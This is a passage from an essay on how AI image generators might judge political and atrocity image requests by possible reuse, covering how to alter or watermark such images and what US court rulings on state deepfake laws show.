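|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's image checks | Yes | Yes, including "prompt intent" | Mainly age, and past misuse in some areas | No |
| OpenAI's rule on hateful symbols | Yes | Probably, if it contains clear praise | Extra protection for minors | No |
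| Google's ban on political deception | Yes | Yes, as evidence of an aim to deceive | No | Public benefit can justify an exception |
| Midjourney's ban on campaign use | Only if it looks like campaign material | Yes, if it reveals the purpose | No | No |
| xAI's general policy | Yes, if harmful or illegal | Not specified | Not specified | Harm to people, in general terms |
| Anthropic's constitution | Yes | Yes, as evidence about everyone who might write it | Only as far as the conversation suggests | Estimated in advance |
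| Rabat Plan of Action | Yes | Yes, as evidence of intent | Standing with the audience | Yes, both |
| Meta's demand for clear intent | Yes | Yes, in the published post | No | No |

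## Judging a request by possible reuse: steps, costs and limits

Company policies give reviewers little help in estimating what strangers might do with a picture. A company that adopted a reuse rule would need a procedure for this, and it could ask five questions:

1. What would a viewer believe if the picture arrived without a caption?
2. Who could use it, and against whom?
3. How likely is that use, and how grave?
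4. Does the picture add anything to what people can already find?
5. Would a changed version serve the requester as well?

The system would then make the picture, change it or refuse it. It could also mark any picture it made as AI-generated.

### How a system could answer

A company could keep the requester's apparent side out of the decision by using two separate checks. In the first, it would read everything the requester wrote, looking only for a stated plan to do harm. In the second, it would use a description of the picture that leaves out the mourner's grief or the admirer's praise. To test what viewers might believe, it could write the captions that different people would add, such as a supporter of each side, an official accused of the killing and someone who earns money from views. If a stranger would believe several of the harmful captions, the picture is easy to reframe.

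The third and fourth questions fit into a rough formula:

added harm = chance of harmful reuse × gravity × share of that harm that existing pictures could not have done

Suppose a reviewer scores gravity from 0 to 10. A photorealistic picture of anonymous rubble might have a 10% chance of harmful reuse and a gravity of 4, but old footage would have worked just as well in four cases out of five. The added harm is 0.1 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The picture of the soldiers might have a 5% chance of harmful reuse and a gravity of 8, and existing pictures would have worked in only one case out of ten. Its added harm is 0.05 × 8 × 0.9 = 0.36, more than four times as much, although misuse is half as likely. These numbers are invented, and the formula is mainly useful for showing two reviewers which guess they disagree about.

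### The soldiers, for both requesters

Without a caption, most viewers would believe that soldiers of a particular army had killed the people in the street. The victims' supporters could use the picture to call for revenge on prisoners or on civilians from the army's country. The army's supporters could use it to frighten people in the next town, and the army's spokesman could cite it as a fake once somebody exposed it. A page seeking views could post it as today's news. Reuse is fairly likely while the war continues, and some of these uses could get people killed.

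The picture can matter even if the army really has killed civilians elsewhere, because people can often expose a recycled photograph by finding an earlier copy, and a newly generated picture has none. A fake can also make it harder to establish what happened when the event was real. During the war of June 2025, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. The attack had taken place, but the Oversight Board notes that forensic analysts later judged the video likely to be AI-generated.

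These answers are the same for the mourner and the admirer. The system should refuse the photorealistic version to both and offer each a drawing with no gore and no real army's uniform. The mourner could use the drawing on a vigil poster.

The admirer may not want a sombre drawing of dead civilians. If he asks for the word "Heroes" across the top, that is a different picture, which praises a massacre no matter who posts it. The system can refuse it for that reason, but it would then also have to refuse the mourner the same word, even if she meant it as bitter irony.

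The procedure would allow many other political pictures, including a still from the Trump Gaza video. The president might well like and post it, which would annoy a satirist but not be serious.

### Changing the picture

Each of the changes that a generator could offer reduces some harms and leaves others.

| Change | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A drawing instead of a photorealistic scene | False reports, and fakes that officials can cite | Incitement |
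| Words as the main subject of the picture | Reframing with a new caption | Removal with an editing tool |
| Invented places and uniforms | False accusations against a real army | False captions, if the scene is photorealistic |
| No identifiable people | Defamation of real individuals | Accusations against a whole group |

Replacing real uniforms with invented ones can make an image easier to misuse. Real uniforms tie the picture to one army, which limits the wars it could plausibly come from. If the generator replaces them with plain green fatigues but keeps the scene photorealistic, people can pass the picture off as evidence from many conflicts. Removing landmarks from a street or turning victims' faces away has the same effect. A generator that makes these changes should therefore also render the scene as a drawing or make the invention obvious, for instance with a flag that no country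 flies.

A drawing isn't a complete safeguard, because anyone can upload it to another generator and ask for a photograph. But that takes an extra step, and someone willing to take it could have asked the other generator for the photograph in the first place.

The requester should also know what the generator changed. If it softens a scene without notice, the mourner may think it misunderstood her and keep rewording the request until a worse image gets through.

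### Marking the picture

C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity) metadata carries a cryptographic signature that lets software detect tampering with the record or the picture. SynthID changes the pixels in ways that people can't see but a detector can find. A visible label is text or a symbol that viewers can read.

| Mark | Cropping | Screenshot | Deliberate removal |
|---|---|---|---|
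| C2PA metadata | Can drop the record or break its link to the picture | Leaves the record behind | Easy |
| SynthID | Google designed it to survive | Usually copies the mark with the pixels | Harder, but heavy editing can damage the mark |
| Visible label | Removes a label near the edge | Copies the label | Easy with an AI editor |

OpenAI uses both C2PA and the SynthID watermark, which it says is meant to make provenance more resilient. Its system card for Images 2.5 gives no figures for how often either mark survives cropping, screenshots or deliberate removal, and OpenAI concedes that "there is no single solution to provenance". Individual pictures that fact-checkers found in circulation provide better evidence.

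On 1 March 2026 an X user posted a picture that supposedly showed rescue workers pulling the body of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, from rubble, and claimed that Iran had released it. Schenk reports in *AI Photo Of Khamenei Body Pulled From Rubble By Rescue Workers* that the fact-checking site Lead Stories uploaded the picture to Google's Gemini, which found a SynthID watermark. The watermark had survived in a copy taken from social media, as it had in the sharpened picture of Alex Pretti's shooting.

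The invisible watermark was more reliable than the other evidence. Gemini also reported that one hand had six fingers, but Schenk counted five. Hive's detection tool gave only a 64.1% chance that the picture was AI-generated. The picture also had two visible marks in Arabic, but anyone could have added them, so they didn't show where it came from.

Two successes don't show how often SynthID survives. Failures are much harder to count, because fact-checkers can't find a watermark that has disappeared. The check Schenk used also detects only Google's mark, so a picture from a generator that doesn't use SynthID would pass it. The absence of a mark is therefore not evidence that a photograph is real.

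Finding a mark can mislead people too. Schenk could learn from Gemini only that Google's tools had generated the picture or edited part of it. Someone trying to discredit a genuine photograph of a massacre could put it through an AI editor, make a trivial change and circulate the marked copy as proof that the photograph was fake. The original would still be unmarked, but its defenders would have to find it and persuade people to look at it.

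Marks also depend on platforms to read and display them. The Oversight Board was concerned by reports that Meta applied C2PA inconsistently even to pictures from its own AI tools, and that only some of these were properly labelled. Meta's labels for manipulated media don't automatically reduce a post's reach, though people who try to share a labelled post may see a warning. WITNESS welcomed the Board's recommendations on provenance but doubted that Meta would act on them, given its record. Alimardani called labels, detection and provenance systems "baseline obligations".

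Marking an image does least to prevent the liar's dividend. A watermark helps fact-checkers expose the mourner's picture, but as soon as they do, the army's spokesman can cite it to dismiss real evidence as fake. Exposing it quickly is still better, because fewer people will have relied on it. But for a convincing fake of a current atrocity, marking the picture is a poor substitute for changing it.

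### The most hostile reuser

If a company refuses to make any image that a stranger could misuse, what everyone else may make depends on what the most hostile stranger it can imagine might do. American free-speech lawyers call a similar problem the *heckler's veto*, in which officials silence a speaker because hostile listeners threaten to cause trouble, giving those listeners control over what the speaker may say.

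Supporters of an army, for example, could exploit this by flooding social media with bad fakes of its crimes until journalists complain and image generators respond by refusing all pictures of that army. There is no known case of this, but it would take very little effort to try.

A strict reuse rule would affect satirists early, because parody has to resemble its target. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", published a video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it a parody. A clip without the label could fool someone, and a cautious reviewer might refuse to make the video for that reason alone.

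The harm could be greater for people who document abuses. Someone who photographs a killing might ask an AI editor to blur a witness's face. The edited picture would show a real army, real bodies and a real street, nearly all the features that counted against the soldiers under the procedure. But this picture is true, and refusing to edit it could leave the witness exposed or the photograph unpublished. Editing it also carries a risk, since the edited copy may contain an AI watermark that the army's defenders can cite against it.

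### What courts have done with similar laws

Several American states have passed laws against deceptive AI pictures and recordings of politicians. Judges have considered whether these laws let the government punish speech for harm it might do, and a reuse rule faces a similar objection.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down California's AB 2839, which covered realistic fakes of candidates that were "reasonably likely" to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. Judge John Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections, but found that the law reached much further than defamation or fraud, which typically require actual harm. The law also punished only unflattering fakes, so one that made a candidate look heroic was legal.

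The provision on who could sue was the closest parallel to the heckler's veto. Any recipient of a deceptive picture could sue, even if the defendant had only republished it. Someone who wanted to silence a satirist could therefore sue simply because they had received the satirist's picture. Mendez wrote that the law allowed almost anyone "to act as a censorship czar".

California argued that satirists could protect themselves with a disclaimer. The judge replied that the required text would fill the screen in many videos, and that a compulsory label on a parody "would kill the joke". On the same day, according to The Washington Times (2025), he entered judgment against a second law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove such material. He had found it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what users post.

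Hawaii prohibited distributing deceptive election media "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate or changing how people voted. In *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (January 2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii permanently blocked the state from enforcing the law. The court objected that speakers would have to guess at the risk and that officials would judge it by their own values and biases. The law even covered a private message to one person who might not vote.

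Dawn O'Brien, one of the people who challenged it, opposed Hawaii's governor, Josh Green, but wanted to post an AI picture of President Trump endorsing him. A system that inferred her side from the request alone might well have assumed she supported both men.

The Hawaiian court also noted that a neutrally worded law can be one-sided in practice. Hawaii's law covered fakes that helped a candidate as well as fakes that hurt one, but the court expected lawsuits only over the hurtful ones, because candidates don't sue over fakes that win them votes. A company that relied on complaints to learn which pictures did harm would have the same problem.

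The Montana case involved smaller alterations. A political committee used AI to add pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates on its flyers, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Three candidates complained. State law required disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Whether a pride flag is negative depends on the voter, and a candidate's admirer could ask for the same flag as a compliment. Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* that the federal court's ruling let the committee go ahead with its advertising for the general election.

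| Law | Latest ruling | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 | August 2025 | Blocked on free-speech grounds |
| California, AB 2655 | August 2025 | Blocked under Section 230; the state appealed |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | January 2026 | Permanently blocked |
| Minnesota, 2023 law | February 2026 | In force while the lawsuit continues |
| Montana, SB 25 | September 2026 | Blocked for the committee and its treasurer only, until the case ends |

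Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes stayed in force during a lawsuit for a reason unrelated to its merits. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a state legislator had waited 16 months before asking for an injunction, which the appeals court thought undercut her claim of urgency.

In California, both sides had filed their main briefs with the appeals court by March 2026, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page that Kohls's lawyers have since updated. The page lists no decision on the appeal. The arguments it describes concern AB 2655, as do those summarized in *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026) by WLF, a legal foundation that supports the satirists. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) also took their side, so concern about such laws extends beyond comedians.

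These rulings don't bind the companies that run image generators, because the First Amendment restrains governments, and a private company may refuse any image request. Hawaii's legislators had even exempted the developers of the tools used to make the fakes.

The judges' reasoning still applies in part. Under a reuse rule, someone must also estimate a risk before any harm has occurred, and the people or models making the estimate have political leanings. A reviewer who finds it easier to imagine misuse by one side would gradually turn the reuse rule into a stance rule. A company whose tools make billions of pictures a week could also affect more speakers than Hawaii's law did.

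### Narrowing the rule

A defender of the reuse rule can answer that it should count only reuse that is both likely and grave. That would allow most satire, because a far-fetched misuse would no longer justify a refusal. It would also make the heckler's trick harder, since a few staged fakes would not make serious harm likely. But nobody has measured how likely or grave reuse is, so reviewers would have to guess. One reviewer might put the chance of reuse at 5% and its gravity at 8, while another puts them at 1% and 2. Both could sound reasonable, but the first reviewer's estimate of the expected harm is 20 times the second's. The Hawaiian court's complaint about biased guesses would apply here too.

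A company can avoid some of the guessing with a short list of clearly defined cases. Mendez suggested that California could limit its law to provable falsehoods about the time, date, place or manner of voting, or to false speech that actually interfered with voters. A generator could refuse realistic notices with the wrong election date, whoever asked for them. A list like this is fairly predictable, but it would miss the soldiers example unless someone had thought to add realistic fakes of atrocities in current wars.

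Another reply is that the system should change a picture before it considers refusing, so that both the mourner and the admirer get something. This works for a vigil poster but much less well for parody, since a version that nobody could mistake for the original may no longer be funny. Requiring words inside the frame would raise the same difficulty as California's disclaimer. The reply fails for someone who needs to edit a real photograph, because turning it into a drawing destroys its value as evidence. Real photographs need a separate rule that permits blurring, cropping and other changes that hide a person without inventing anything. A system could check its edit against the upload for added content, but it would still have trouble telling whether the upload was genuine.

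The company should also apply the same test to both sides. It could check this by swapping the armies in paired prompts and investigating any difference in the answers. This would catch a reviewer who treated fakes of one army as propaganda and fakes of the other as art. Yet equal answers can still impose unequal burdens. If one army has killed far more civilians, its victims have more reason to want pictures of such killings, so refusing all such pictures hurts them more. The risks may also differ, because one side may have a much larger network ready to spread fakes. An honest reviewer would then give different answers for the two armies, and outsiders would struggle to tell that from favouritism.

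Together, these replies make the objection much weaker for pictures that few people would mistake for records of real events, but they don't remove it. The objection remains strong for realistic satire and edited evidence, where a company has to accept either some harmful reuse or some unfair refusals.

### What the requester's purpose should still decide

A system that follows a reuse rule can still consider what people write about their plans. If the mourner adds that she will post the picture of the soldiers as yesterday's news from a named town, the system should refuse because she plans to deceive people, even if it would otherwise have made the picture. It should also refuse someone who wants a drawing of a hanged man to send to a neighbour, because the drawing is aimed at a particular person, though it might be harmless in a history book.

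A requester's admission of a harmful purpose should count for more than an assurance of a harmless one, because people rarely invent a purpose that will get them refused. The system should still take the admission into account if the same person deletes it and tries again. People can avoid this check by opening a new account, so it mostly catches those who are careless or frank, but it is worth having because it burdens few other people.

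Minnesota's deepfake law also depends on purpose. When X challenged it, a judge ruled that the company lacked standing on one claim because it had not shown that it ever spread deepfakes with the specific intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that she described X as "agnostic" about why users post them. An image generator, too, often has no information about a user's purpose unless the user states it.

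Verified professional use should also count, but less than a newsroom might expect. A verified human rights group could reasonably get more freedom to edit graphic photographs, and a film company could get realistic battle scenes set in an invented country. Neither should get a convincing fake of a current massacre without strong reasons, because strangers can reuse the file even if the requester is verified. Fact-checkers who want to teach readers what fakes look like can usually use one that is already circulating, with a large label across the middle.

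However, tools that blur faces or remove location data to protect people should be open to everyone, without identity verification. They don't create false scenes. Someone who photographs bloodstains on a pavement while hiding a phone from the police is unlikely to send a company a passport first, and the people who need these tools most are often those for whom identifying themselves is most dangerous.
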